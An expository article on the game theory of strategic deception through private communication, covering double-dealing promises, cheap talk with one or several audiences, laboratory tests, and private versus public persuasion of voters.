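# Strategic deception through private communication in multi-player games

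## How private channels make double-dealing possible

Double-dealing means keeping one's word to some people while breaking it with others. For example, a minister might promise the same vacant post to two colleagues. To hide the deception, the double-dealer depends on a private channel, a means of communication that only some of the people involved can observe. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome depends on what others decide, can help work out when double-dealing benefits the deceiver and whether sensible people should ever be deceived by it.

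### Players, payoffs and cheap talk

The players in a game may be people, firms, states or computer programs. Each player has a strategy, a plan for what to do in every situation that can come up. Together, the strategies determine each player's payoff, a number for how well that player does. When chance is involved, players go by the expected payoff, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Crawford (2019), in the lecture *Deceived while Rational*, points out that this concept combines two assumptions. The first, that players choose sensibly given what they believe, is modest. The second, that their beliefs about one another's strategies are correct, is much stronger and makes deception look impossible at first sight.

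Most of this talk is cheap talk, a term Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, used for communication that is costless, nonbinding and impossible for outsiders to verify. Such talk can still be informative. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain why with a job applicant, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low, and an employer, Rayco, that does not. Rayco has a demanding job and an undemanding one to fill. Suppose Sally gains 2 from the demanding job if her ability is high, 1 from the undemanding job if it is low, and nothing from a mismatch. She has no reason to lie, so Rayco can believe her. But if she would also gain 2 from the demanding job with low ability, Sally will claim high ability whatever the truth, and Rayco learns nothing from the claim. In intermediate cases, where Sally would like to exaggerate only a little, vague statements can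 still convey some information.

Ignoring talk is always an equilibrium. If the listener ignores what is said, the speaker has no reason to say anything informative, and if the speaker says nothing informative, the listener is right to ignore it. Farrell and Rabin find this "babbling equilibrium" absurd when the two sides share a language and an interest. They argue that people start from the literal meaning of a message and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. When interests are directly opposed, however, babbling is the only equilibrium. Crawford explains that a listener who learned something useful from the message would act on it and gain at the speaker's expense, so the speaker would do better to say something uninformative.

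A public message is one that every player sees, and that every player knows the others see. An email that lists all its recipients is public among them, but the same text sent to each person separately is not, even if everyone reads it, because nobody can tell what the others received.

### Why it takes three

With two players, the distinction between private and public communication hardly matters. A can lie to B or break a promise to B, but there is nobody else to whom A could say something different or keep the same promise. B has to consider whether A's words match the facts or A's later conduct. If there is a third player, C, and A talks privately with each of them, B also has to consider what A told C, which B cannot determine from its own correspondence. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, a manuscript that the *Journal of Political Economy* published in 2020, models one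 speaker and one listener. Sobel notes that adding players does not change the definition of a lie but makes it possible to deceive or harm only some of them.

### One ticket, two promises

Suppose A has one spare ticket, which it can deliver to either B or C. Each of them can pay A 2 in advance for a promise of the ticket. The ticket is worth 3 to whoever gets it, so a buyer gains 1 if A keeps the promise and loses 2 if A breaks it.

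If A makes its offers in public, it can sell only one promise. Once C has heard A promise the ticket to B, C knows there is nothing left to buy. If A publicly promised the ticket to both, each would see that A can keep only one promise. A promise with even odds of being kept is worth 1.5, less than the price of 2, so neither would pay. A therefore sells once and earns 2, and the buyer gains 1.

A can privately tell B that the ticket is B's and tell C that it is C's. Sending different players contradictory messages on the same matter is called equivocation. Both buyers pay, so A earns 4, while one buyer gains 1 and the other loses 2. The three payoffs add up to 3 whether A makes one promise or two, so A's extra 2 come from the buyer who goes without.

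B and C can estimate how likely it is that a promise comes from a double-dealer. Let q be the share of double-dealers among sellers, and suppose that buyers know it. An honest seller picks one of the two buyers at random and makes a promise only to that one. A double-dealer promises both and then serves one at random. If q is 0.2, then on 100 such occasions B faces a double-dealer 20 times and receives a promise every time. B faces an honest seller the other 80 times and receives a promise about half the time, or 40 times. So 20 of B's 60 promises, or one in three, come from double-dealers, although only one seller in five is a double-dealer.

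The general formula follows from Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. B receives a promise from a double-dealer with probability q and from an honest seller with probability (1 − q)/2, which makes (1 + q)/2 altogether. Hence

P(double-dealer, given a promise) = q ÷ (1 + q)/2 = 2q/(1 + q).

A double-dealer keeps half of its promises, so the promise B holds will be kept with probability 1 − q/(1 + q) = 1/(1 + q), and it is worth 3/(1 + q) on average. B pays 2 for it only if that average is at least 2, which requires q to be at most one half.

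| Share of double-dealers (q) | Revised share after a promise | Chance that A keeps the promise | Average worth of the promise | B's decision at a price of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.00 | pays |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 2.50 | pays |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.00 | indifferent |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 1.88 | refuses |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.50 | refuses |

Receiving a promise is therefore evidence of double-dealing, because double-dealers make twice as many promises as honest sellers. A buyer who receives no promise can conclude that the seller is honest, but by then no ticket is available.

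The example also shows that nobody buys from a seller they are certain is double-dealing. When q is 1, A earns nothing in private, which is less than the 2 it could have earned by selling openly. Double-dealers therefore need there to be enough honest sellers that buyers will risk a private deal. This result depends on the price. If the ticket were worth 4 or more, buyers would pay 2 even to a known double-dealer, much as they might buy a lottery ticket, and A would be deceiving nobody.

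The calculation takes the honest sellers as given. According to the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides *Cheap Talk* (2024), no equilibrium has informative messages when the speaker always wants the same response from the listener, as A does in always wanting the money. If every seller cared only about income, all of them would promise twice and the trade in private promises would stop. Something outside the example, such as conscience or the law, must keep some sellers honest. This is plausible, since Farrell and Rabin remark that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should, and to question each other less as well.

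### Lying, deception and damage

Sobel's 2020 article distinguishes lying, deception and damage, although in everyday speech the words "lied to", "deceived" and "cheated" are more or less interchangeable. A statement is a lie if it has an accepted meaning that the speaker believes to be false, regardless of how the listener reacts. A message is deceptive if the speaker could have sent another that left the listener's beliefs closer to the truth. It is damaging if another available message would have led the listener to a decision with a higher payoff.

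The 2019 manuscript makes "further from the truth" exact. Write μ(·|m) for the probabilities that the listener assigns to the possible states of the world after hearing message m, and let θ be the true state. Then m is deceptive if there is an alternative message n, after which the listener would give θ some probability, such that

μ(·|m) = p · μ(·|n) + (1 − p) · ρ,

where p is less than 1 and ρ is a set of beliefs that gives θ no probability at all. The beliefs after m are thus what n would have produced, diluted with something false.

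The ticket example fits this formula. The true state is that A is a double-dealer, and n is an admission, which B would believe, that A is promising the ticket to both. The admission would make B certain of the truth, but after the promise B gives it a probability of only 2q/(1 + q). This is p, and it matches the figure from Bayes's rule. When double-dealers are rare, p is close to 0 and the deception is severe. As q approaches 1, p does too, and the deception vanishes, even though A makes the same false promise.

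If A tells each buyer that the ticket is reserved for that buyer alone, it lies twice. It also deceives both buyers as long as q is below 1, but it damages only one, because the buyer who gets the ticket comes out 1 ahead. If A says only "I will deliver to you" while planning to toss a coin, the statement is harder to classify as a lie. Sobel is unsure whether misleading statements about probabilities count as lies, but the statement makes B's beliefs less accurate either way.

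People often tell lies that deceive no one. Sellers exaggerate the quality of their goods and referees exaggerate their recommendations, but readers who know this discount the claims accordingly. Sobel calls such exaggeration "puffery". Crawford illustrates the reverse, a truth that deceives, with an episode from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*. General Kongming lights campfires along the road where he is waiting in ambush. Cao Cao, who is fleeing, expects a trick, concludes that the road is safe and walks into the trap.

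A penalty for dishonesty can target lying, deception, or only messages that involve both. In *Truth and Deception*, Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026) model a speaker whose prescribed language describes the facts imperfectly. The speaker incurs one penalty for departing from that language and another for distorting the listener's beliefs. A higher penalty for lying reduces exaggeration, but listeners learn less because speakers keep to the prescribed wording, including its imperfections. A higher penalty for deception leads speakers to filter out the imperfections. They also exaggerate more, but predictably enough for listeners to correct for it, so listeners learn more. A third penalty applies only to messages that are both untrue and misleading. Alone, it still lets half of the language's imperfections through to the listener, but combined with a high enough penalty for deception, it can bring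 nearly full disclosure while the speaker incurs only small penalties. This third penalty fits the double-dealer's promise, which is both untrue and misleading, though the model has only one listener.

### Can rational listeners be deceived?

In the earlier example, B receives 60 promises when q is 0.2. If B pays for all of them, it spends 120 and gets 50 tickets worth 150. The other 10 times, A takes B's money and gives the ticket to C. B knows in advance that this will happen about 10 times but cannot tell which promises A will break. Refusing every promise would avoid losses of 20 but forgo gains of 50, so paying is the right policy even though A sometimes cheats B.

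Sobel describes the same situation in cheap talk generally. In particular cases, the speaker leads a rational listener to a worse decision than another message would have, although the listener is not deceived "on average". The listener knows this and can prevent it only by ignoring the speaker. This kind of deception requires messages that are partly informative, because listeners ignore messages that carry no information and cannot be misled by messages that reveal the whole truth. Messages can be partly informative when some speakers are honest and others are not. Sobel cites Morgan and Stocken's model of stock recommendations, in which some analysts share the investor's interests and others want to raise the stock's price. This mixture allows more deception than a population of only biased analysts would.

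Not everyone accepts this use of the word. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, whom Sobel quotes, regard false beliefs as "clearly incompatible with traditional equilibrium analysis". For them, a belief is false only if it conflicts with the listener's prior information and the strategies in play. On that view B held no false belief, because it correctly put the chance of a double-dealer at one third. The dispute is largely about wording, but Sobel's usage suits double-dealing better, since under the stricter one A could take B's money ten times in sixty without deceiving anybody. The stricter view does highlight a real limit, which is that rational buyers never lose on average because they stop paying once q passes one half.

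### Naive listeners and unknown channels

Less careful buyers have no such protection. The mildest mistake is to forget that receiving a promise is itself evidence of double-dealing. A buyer who knows q but does not revise it after receiving the promise values the promise at 3 × (1 − q/2) and keeps paying until q reaches two thirds. When q is between one half and two thirds, this buyer loses money on average despite knowing exactly how common double-dealers are.

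People do make this kind of mistake. Crawford describes experiments by Brocas and colleagues in which two players, each with part of the relevant information, decide whether to bet against each other. A player may know only that betting pays either 30 or 5, with equal chances, while passing pays 10. Betting looks attractive because it pays 17.5 on average. But a player who considers the opponent's choice can work out that the opponent would agree to bet only when the player would get 5. In equilibrium nobody bets, yet half of the subjects did.

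Credulous buyers, who take every promise literally, pay at any q. When all the sellers are double-dealers, these buyers lose 0.5 on average each time, and A can keep earning 4 from them long after the careful buyers have left. In *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, Crawford (2003) analysed mixed populations like this, starting from the Allied feint at Calais before the Normandy landings. In some leading cases, rational players exploit the less rational ones without being fooled themselves.

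A study by Wang, Spezio and Camerer, which Crawford reviews, tested how credulous people are. A sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and sent a message about it to a receiver, who did best by choosing the true number. The sender wanted the receiver to choose a number higher than the true one by 0, 1 or 2, depending on the treatment. With a gap of 2, receivers in equilibrium should ignore the messages and always choose 3. In practice, senders exaggerated, but their messages still varied with the true number, and receivers trusted them more than the senders' actual truthfulness justified.

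Listeners can also be misled when what they know is accurate but too coarse. *A Theory of Deception* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2010) models players who know an opponent's average behaviour across several situations but not how it differs between them. Private channels make this error more likely. Suppose a seller makes equally many public and private promises, and keeps all of the public ones but only half of the private ones. If a kept promise is worth 3 and a broken one nothing, a private promise is worth 1.5 on average. A buyer who knows only that the seller keeps three promises in four values it at 2.25, and would pay 2 for it.

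In *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, Ettinger and Jehiel (2021) tested a related tactic in a game that mixed benevolent and malevolent senders and gave one period more weight than the rest. About a quarter of the time, malevolent senders told the truth until the key period and then lied. This tactic earned more than any other observed, and most receivers who had not yet caught a lie showed no extra caution in the key period. The results are consistent with three quarters of the subjects reasoning coarsely.

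A listener who does not know that the private channel exists is worse placed than any of these. Suppose B believes that A makes all its offers in public. B has heard no offer to C, concludes that there was none, and values the promise at the full 3. B will pay even if every seller is a double-dealer. B's reasoning is sound, but B wrongly believes the game is one in which A cannot sell the ticket twice, and so has no reason to suspect the promise. Ordinary equilibrium analysis does not cover such a listener, because it assumes that all the players know the rules. Sobel comes closest in a remark about speakers and listeners who start from different beliefs. He judges deception there by what the speaker expects the listener to think, and adds that a speaker may then try to deceive and fail. For example, A may be counting on B's ignorance of the line to C when B has already found out about it.

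## One speaker and several listeners: private claims against public ones

The seller of the single ticket made promises about its own conduct. A speaker can also double-deal by making conflicting claims about facts, as when a firm tells its investors that profits are high and its union that they are low. Whether a listener can believe such a claim depends on who else hears it.

### Two states and two listeners

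*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) presents the simplest model of this problem. The world is in state 1 or state 2. The speaker knows which, but the two listeners, Q and R, know only how likely each state is. Each listener has two actions, one right in state 1 and the other in state 2. Each listener's payoff depends only on the state and that listener's own action. The speaker's payoff is the sum of a part that depends on Q's action and a part that depends on R's.

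Four numbers describe the speaker's interests. If Q takes the right action, the speaker receives v1 in state 1 and v2 in state 2. If R takes the right action, the speaker receives w1 or w2. The speaker receives nothing from a listener who takes the wrong action, so a negative number means that the speaker would prefer that listener to take the wrong action.

Suppose that the speaker talks to Q alone and that Q believes what it hears. In state 1, the truth earns the speaker v1 and a lie earns 0, so the speaker is honest only if v1 is at least 0. In state 2, it is honest only if v2 is at least 0. If either number is negative, Q cannot take the speaker at its word. The same reasoning applies to R. In public, one statement reaches both listeners, so the truth earns v1 + w1 in state 1 and v2 + w2 in state 2, and a lie still earns 0. The conditions for honest talk are therefore:

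- in private with Q: v1 ≥ 0 and v2 ≥ 0
- in private with R: w1 ≥ 0 and w2 ≥ 0
- in public: v1 + w1 ≥ 0 and v2 + w2 ≥ 0

If both listeners can trust the speaker in private, they can also trust it in public, because the sum of two non-negative numbers is non-negative. The reverse does not hold, because a large positive number can outweigh a small negative one.

### The five cases

These conditions can combine in five ways.

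| Case | (v1, v2) | (w1, w2) | Sums | Honest in private | Honest in public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | (2, 2) | (1, 1) | (3, 3) | with both | yes |
| One-sided discipline | (3, 3) | (−1, −2) | (2, 1) | with Q only | yes |
| Mutual discipline | (3, −1) | (−1, 3) | (2, 2) | with neither | yes |
| Subversion | (2, 2) | (−3, 1) | (−1, 3) | with Q only | no |
| No communication | (−2, 1) | (−1, 2) | (−3, 3) | with neither | no |

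Mutual discipline is the case in which a public message prevents equivocation. The speaker, such as the firm with investors and a union, always wants Q to believe in state 1 and R to believe in state 2. In private, it would tell each listener what it wants that listener to believe, whatever the facts, so neither would learn anything. In public, it has to tell both the same thing. In state 1, the speaker gains 3 from Q and loses 1 from R by telling the truth, for a total of 2, and gains nothing by lying. In state 2, the roles of Q and R are reversed and the total for telling the truth is again 2.

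With one-sided discipline, the speaker would lie to R in private but not in public, because a public lie would also mislead Q, and Q's good decisions matter more to the speaker. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a firm that addresses both the capital market and a rival considering entering its industry. In private, the firm would always tell the rival whatever discourages entry. If the firm depends heavily on outside capital, its public statements to investors are honest, and the rival can learn from them.

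If the firm worries more about the rival than about investors, the result is subversion, in which speaking publicly prevents honesty that would be possible in private. In the table's example, Q could trust the speaker in private. In state 1, however, the speaker loses 3 if R decides correctly, more than the 2 it gains from Q. In public it would therefore claim state 2 in both states, and neither listener could learn anything. Letters of recommendation may work this way, since a referee may write less honestly if the candidate will read the letter. Negotiations between heads of state may too, because in public, statements meant to please people at home can replace informative ones.

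The model rules out a sixth case, in which the speaker can inform each listener in private but neither in public. *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences* (McLean, 2008) showed that this "mutual subversion" becomes possible with three states. The speaker can then reveal whether one particular state holds without distinguishing between the other two. In McLean's example, someone explains a plan to two potential sponsors who share its general aim but have opposite views on how to carry it out. McLean also found cases with three listeners in which the speaker is honest with one only if both others are present. For instance, a politician may be honest with voters only because foreign investors and the European Union are also listening.

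### When the speaker prefers to reveal nothing

In Farrell and Gibbons's model, information can't hurt the listeners, but the speaker may do better if they don't have it. Their example is a boss with two candidates for one promotion. Q gets the promotion in state 1, and R gets it in state 2. Each candidate must decide now whether to stay or take another job, and the boss would like both to stay. The payoffs from the mutual discipline case fit this situation. If the boss honestly announces the state in public, the winner stays and the loser leaves, so the boss gets 3 minus 1, or 2. If both stay, the boss gets 3.

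Whether both candidates stay without any news depends on how much they would lose from each kind of mistake. Suppose the right decision is worth 3 to a candidate who will get the promotion and 1 to a candidate who will not, while a wrong decision is worth nothing. A candidate who expects the promotion with probability p then stays if 3p is greater than 1 − p, which means p is above one quarter. Both candidates therefore stay if Q's chance is between one quarter and three quarters. In that case, the boss gains as much by saying nothing as by making two false promises that both candidates believe.

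This does not work if the candidates' prospects are too unequal. If Q's chance is 0.9, R leaves unless the boss gives R a reason to stay. Silence then earns the boss 2 when Q gets the promotion and nothing when R does, so an honest announcement is at least as good in either state. Listeners would also find it hard to dismiss an honest announcement. The boss could unexpectedly say that R will get the promotion and point out that there would be no reason to say so if it were false, and R would have no good counterargument. A boss who prefers silence has no reason to make this argument, and Farrell and Gibbons expect such a boss to avoid public statements but perhaps to talk freely in private, where nobody learns anything from what the boss says.

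### Listeners with different biases

In a model with two states and no randomising, the speaker reveals either everything or nothing. *How to talk to multiple audiences* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2011) allows for partial revelation. In its main example, the state θ is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. Each of two listeners chooses a number as its action. The speaker wants both actions to equal θ, while listener i wants its own action to equal θ + bᵢ, where bᵢ is that listener's bias. Each listener's loss is the squared distance between its action and the one it wants, and the speaker's loss is the sum of the squared distances between the two actions and θ.

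In private, the speaker treats each listener as if the other did not exist. It can tell an unbiased listener exactly what θ is. With a biased listener, the most it can do is indicate a range. Suppose that it says "low" when θ is below some cutoff x and "high" otherwise. After "low", the listener expects θ to be x/2 on average and chooses x/2 + b. After "high", it chooses (1 + x)/2 + b. When θ is exactly x, the speaker must be indifferent between the two messages, so x has to lie halfway between the two actions:

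x = ½ [x/2 + b + (1 + x)/2 + b], which gives x = ½ + 2b.

This cutoff falls between 0 and 1 only if b is between −¼ and ¼. A listener with a larger bias learns nothing in private.

In public, suppose that both listeners take the speaker at its word and that the speaker overstates θ by an amount d. The listeners then miss the speaker's preferred action by d + b1 and d + b2, and the speaker's total loss is

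(d + b1)² + (d + b2)² = 2(d + b̄)² + ½(b1 − b2)²,

where b̄ is the average of the two biases. The last term does not depend on what the speaker says. The speaker therefore behaves as it would towards a single listener with the average bias.

When two listeners have biases of −½ and ½, neither learns anything from private messages. One chooses 0 and the other 1 regardless of θ, and the speaker's expected loss is 2/3. In public, the biases offset each other, averaging 0, so the speaker has no reason to misreport θ in either direction (mutual discipline). Both listeners learn θ exactly, and the speaker's loss falls to 1/2.

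Biases of 0 and ½ produce subversion. In private, the unbiased listener learns θ exactly and the other learns nothing, for an expected loss of 1/3. In public, the average bias is ¼, which is just enough to prevent any informative message, so neither listener learns anything and the expected loss rises to 5/12.

More generally, Goltsman and Pavlov find that private talk is at least as good for the speaker as public talk when the average bias is large, and that public talk is better when the average is small and the listeners are far apart. When both are small, either kind of talk may be better. Mutual subversion cannot occur in their model because the average of two small biases is also small.

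### Combining public and private messages

A speaker who can send both private and public messages can do at least as well as with only one kind, since the other can always be left uninformative, and can sometimes do better. Goltsman and Pavlov show this with biases of 0 and ¼. The speaker's average payoff is −0.146 under the best purely private arrangement and −0.135 under the best purely public one, which has a cutoff of 0.75 between "low" and "high". The following combination gives −0.129.

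The speaker first announces in public whether θ is below or above 0.732. If θ is above, the speaker also tells the unbiased listener the exact value in private. If θ is below, the speaker says nothing more. The biased listener never receives a useful private message.

The public announcement stops the speaker from gaining by telling the two listeners different things. Suppose that θ is just above the cutoff. The speaker would like to give the unbiased listener the exact value and tell the biased listener "low", because "high" would lead the biased listener to choose 1.116, which is much further from θ than the 0.616 it would choose after "low". With only private messages, the speaker would do this, and the biased listener would stop believing it. When both listeners hear the same announcement, "low" also leaves the unbiased listener with only a rough idea of θ, and this loss deters the speaker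 from lying about which side of the cutoff θ is on.

The equilibrium is vulnerable because it requires the unbiased listener to ignore any private message after a public "low", even though the speaker and this listener then have identical interests and would both gain if the speaker revealed θ. The listener would find it hard to ignore the unexpected speech that Farrell and Gibbons describe. If the listener started to believe it, the speaker would no longer lose anything by saying "low" publicly, and the biased listener could not trust the public claim.

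Combining public and private messages can help even when the listeners are identical. When both have a bias of ¼, neither public nor private talk alone conveys anything. In Goltsman and Pavlov's example, the speaker publicly announces whether θ lies between about 0.021 and 0.932. If it doesn't, the speaker privately tells one listener whether it is above or below that range. The other listener has to act on the public announcement alone, and this difference makes the announcement credible.

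### A laboratory test

*Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* (Battaglini and Makarov, 2010) tested the five cases with 48 Princeton students in four sessions. In each round, a speaker saw the result of a coin toss and sent the message "Heads" or "Tails", which could be false. The students first played 18 rounds in pairs and then 20 rounds in groups of three, with new groups and roles every round. In the groups of three, both listeners received the same message, and everyone knew this.

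Each three-person game combined two of the two-person games. In the mutual discipline game, for example, the speaker gained 20 points if listener 1 chose correctly after tails but lost 10 if it chose correctly after heads. These payoffs were reversed for listener 2. The speaker therefore had a reason to lie in one of the two states when alone with either listener, but when both were listening, telling the truth earned 10 points more than lying, whichever state occurred.

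The table shows how often speakers told the truth and how often listeners acted as if the public message were true. If messages or reactions are uninformative, these figures should be about 50%.

| Case | Truthful, alone with listener 1 | Truthful, alone with listener 2 | Truthful in public | Listener 1 believed the public message | Listener 2 believed the public message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
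| Full communication | 97% | 96% | 100% | 98% | 97% |
| One-sided discipline | 96% | 72% | 92% | 97% | 17% |
| Mutual discipline | 43% | 63% | 94% | 95% | 92% |
| Subversion | 97% | 72% | 80% | 22% | 69% |
| No communication | 72% | 63% | 56% | 55% | 70% |

Battaglini and Makarov compared each public game with its two component games, which makes ten comparisons. In all ten, adding the second listener raised truthfulness, lowered it or left it about the same, and the direction matched the theory. Mutual discipline had the largest effect, raising truthfulness from 43% and 63% in the component games to 94% in the public game. Subversion lowered it from 97% to 80%, much less than the fall to 50% that the theory predicts.

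Listeners had more trouble, matching the theory in eight of the ten comparisons. The clearest failure was under one-sided discipline, where listener 2 believed only 17% of the public messages although 92% were true. Battaglini and Makarov suggest that these listeners looked at their own conflict with the speaker and ignored the other listener, whose presence kept the speaker honest. Listener 1 made a similarly serious mistake under subversion, believing 22% of messages when 80% were true. These errors became less frequent over the 20 rounds, and declined fastest in the games where a listener's own relationship with the speaker was a misleading guide to the speaker's honesty.

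Lone listeners could also be too trusting. In the two component games of mutual discipline, they believed 81% and 85% of messages, though only 43% and 63%, respectively, were true. The conflict of interest in these games may have been harder to notice because it existed in only one of the two states.

Each private game in the experiment had only one listener, so no speaker could send two different private messages in the same round. In theory this makes no difference, because a speaker with two private channels treats each conversation separately, but the results cannot show whether people tell two listeners different things when they can. The listeners' payoffs also did not affect each other. Li and Peeters, in *Cheap talk with multiple strategically interacting audiences*, studied a firm with a reason to understate the size of its market to two potential entrants. The speakers revealed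 more than standard theory predicts and the entrants took notice, but entry was no more efficient than it would have been without communication.

### Winning two votes out of three

A speaker does not always need to convince everyone. Suppose a proposal is good with probability 0.3 and bad otherwise, and it passes if two of three voters approve. Each voter approves if the probability that the proposal is good is at least 0.5, given what that voter has heard. The speaker wants the proposal to pass whether it is good or bad.

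We assume for now that the speaker can commit to a rule for how its messages will depend on the facts, and that it announces this rule before learning whether the proposal is good. Economists call this Bayesian persuasion. *Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion* (2024) describes the private version, in which each listener has its own belief threshold and receives a recommendation to approve or reject through its own channel. *Multi-Channel Bayesian Persuasion* (2021) covers cases between private and public, such as a politician who uses several media channels that each reach only part of the public.

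With public messages, the speaker should always recommend a good proposal and recommend a bad one with some probability r. After a recommendation, the probability that the proposal is good is 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7r). This is at least 0.5 when 0.7r is at most 0.3, so the speaker sets r to 3/7. The proposal then passes with probability 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. The general formula in *Persuasion in Networks* (2024) gives the same result.

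With private messages, the speaker can make fewer false recommendations. It recommends a good proposal to all three voters. If the proposal is bad, then with probability r it picks two voters at random, recommends the proposal to them and tells the third to reject it. Otherwise it tells all three to reject it. Any given voter receives a false recommendation with probability 0.7 × 2r/3, which must not exceed 0.3, so r can be at most 9/14. At that value, the proposal passes with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 9/14 = 0.75.

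Out of 100 proposals, 30 are good and 70 are bad. Each of the three voters tolerates 30 false recommendations along with the 30 true ones, so the speaker can make 90 false recommendations in total. A public recommendation reaches all three voters, so each bad proposal that passes uses three false recommendations, and at most 30 can pass. In private, the speaker can mislead only the two voters whose approval it needs and tell the third the truth, so 45 can pass.

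### Voters who ask when their vote decides

The private plan works if voters care only about whether their own vote was right. But in a real vote, people may care about the outcome. They then have to consider when their vote makes a difference, which is when exactly one of the other two voters approves.

If the proposal is good, all three voters receive a recommendation to approve it, and no single voter can change the outcome because the other two approve. If the proposal is bad and a voter receives a recommendation, exactly one other voter has received one too, so either of them can change the outcome by rejecting. A voter's response to a recommendation therefore affects the outcome only when the recommendation is false. A voter who understands this should reject the proposal after being told to approve it, so the plan fails.

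*Persuading Strategic Voters*, a working paper by Kerman, Herings and Karos, gives the general version of this result. When voters simply follow their beliefs, the speaker's best plan is one under which doing so is in no voter's interest. Unless the decision has to be unanimous, the speaker's best alternative is a plan under which no single vote ever decides the outcome. With three voters, this means either all approve or none do. The speaker then needs three false recommendations per success and gets a probability of 0.6, the same as in public.

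Larger groups give the speaker more room to deceive. If a proposal needs three of five votes, the speaker can send false recommendations to four voters, so that no single voter can change the result by defecting. The five voters together tolerate 150 false recommendations per 100 proposals, and each bad proposal uses four, so 37.5 bad proposals pass. A proposal then passes with total probability 0.675, which is better for the speaker than the 0.6 from public recommendations but well below the 0.8 that would be possible if voters did not consider when their own votes would be decisive.

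Differences among voters can also restore some of the advantage. In *Discriminatory Persuasion*, Chan, Li and Wang (2015) consider voters who are not all equally easy to convince. The speaker's best private messages create several possible majorities, each winning by a single vote. A voter belongs to more than one of them and cannot tell from a private message which has formed, so knowing that their vote is decisive no longer reveals what the speaker is hiding. In *Pivotal persuasion*, Chan, Gupta and colleagues (2019) studied voters who bear different personal costs for supporting a proposal. Private communication again makes the proposal more likely to pass, and the voters with the lowest costs are the most likely to support it when it is a mistake.

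### Lying to a majority without a commitment

All of these plans require the speaker to commit to a rule. In the three-voter plan, the speaker has to let 25 of the 70 bad proposals fail, even though two more lies would get each of them through. No voter could detect a violation from a single private message, so a speaker who only wants to win will break the rule unless something enforces it.

*Persuading part of an audience* (Salcedo, 2019) showed that a speaker can sometimes persuade a majority with cheap talk alone. A politician knows whether the state is good or bad for her candidacy. If it is good, she privately tells every voter so. If it is bad, she randomly picks just enough voters to win, tells them it is good and tells the rest the truth. She wins in both cases and loses nothing by being honest with voters she does not need, and these honest messages make the false ones credible.

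The plan requires voters to be fairly optimistic from the start. Let p be the initial probability of the good state and g the fraction of voters whom the politician needs. A voter who hears "good" then believes it with probability

p ÷ [p + (1 − p)g].

If she needs two votes out of three, this reaches 0.5 only when p is at least 0.4. When p is 0.3, as before, it is only 0.39 and the plan fails. A speaker who could commit to a strategy in advance could lie less often, but this politician cannot credibly promise to tell the truth when a lie would win her the vote.

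Having more voters helps, because a bare majority becomes a smaller fraction of them. At p = 0.36, the plan fails with seven voters, where a majority is four-sevenths, but works with nine, where it is five-ninths. In a very large electorate, it works for any p above one third. The plan can work at a lower p if the speaker needs to persuade only a small part of the audience. A job applicant who needs one offer from three employers could use it at p = 0.3, since an employer who hears "good" would think it 56% likely to be true.

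A politician cannot do this with public messages. Because everyone hears the same thing, she cannot tell the truth only to the voters whose support she doesn't need. To win in both states, she has to say "good" in both, so voters learn nothing about the state from her message.

### Why a committee chair may do better in public

Du, Li and Xu (2026), in *Going Public*, reach the opposite conclusion for a similar vote. A committee leader publicly chooses an investigation, but only she sees the result. She then decides whether to propose a project, and proposing slightly lowers her payoff. She talks to the members before they vote, and the project goes ahead if enough of them accept it. Each member has a small chance of voting at random, so any vote might decide the outcome.

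Once the leader has decided to propose the project, she wants every member to accept it, whatever the investigation found. In private, she therefore sends each member the message most likely to win that member's vote. The members know this, so they learn nothing from her messages beyond the fact that she made the proposal. She could achieve the same results with uninformative messages, which she can also send in public, so public messages can produce every outcome that private ones can.

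Public messages are sometimes strictly better than private ones. Du and colleagues show that, when payoffs are linear in the state, this can happen only if two members are "conflicting allies", meaning that each would support the leader in some situations she also favours, but never in the same situations as the other. Suppose a trade bill needs only one vote to pass. It benefits producers by either 0.3 or 0.7, with equal probability, and harms consumers more when that benefit is larger. The consumers' representative accepts the bill if the expected benefit to producers is below 0.4, while the producers' representative accepts it only if that benefit is above 0.6.

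In public, the chair can report the benefit truthfully. A report of 0.3 wins the first member's vote and a report of 0.7 wins the second's, so she gets one vote either way and has no reason to lie. In private, she would tell the first member 0.3 and the second 0.7 every time, because two votes are safer than one when members occasionally vote at random. Both members would expect this and disregard her report. They would then expect a benefit of 0.5 and reject the bill, so she would lose the vote she could have won in public.

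### The assumptions behind the different results

Salcedo and Du et al. both study cheap talk before a vote, but their speakers value extra votes differently. Salcedo's politician does not care about votes beyond those she needs, so she can tell the truth to the voters whose support she can do without. Du et al.'s committee leader wants extra votes as insurance. If Salcedo's voters also had a small chance of voting at random, the politician would want extra votes too. She would then tell everyone that the state was good, and nobody would have a reason to believe her.

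The two models also differ in that Salcedo's voters care about their own choice, while the committee members care about whether the project goes ahead. If the politician's voters cared about the outcome, her plan would run into the same problem as the committed speaker's. Everyone votes for her in the good state, so a single vote could change the result only in the bad state.

| Model | Does a commitment bind the messages? | What does a listener care about? | What does the speaker want? | Which messages serve the speaker better? |
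|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farrell and Gibbons; Goltsman and Pavlov | no | its own action | actions that suit the state, from both listeners | depends on the listeners' interests |
| Committed speaker, three voters | yes | its own vote | any two votes | private (0.75 against 0.6) |
| Committed speaker, three voters | yes | the outcome | any two votes | neither (0.6 for both) |
| Salcedo | no | its own vote | just enough votes | private, if voters are optimistic enough |
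| Du and colleagues | no | the outcome | every vote it can get | public, or neither |

Commitment matters because it lets a speaker limit its own lying. Du and colleagues note that private communication was better in *Pivotal persuasion*, where the speaker had full commitment, and they attribute their opposite result to the lack of full commitment in their model. Their committee leader can commit to an investigation but not to reporting its findings honestly.

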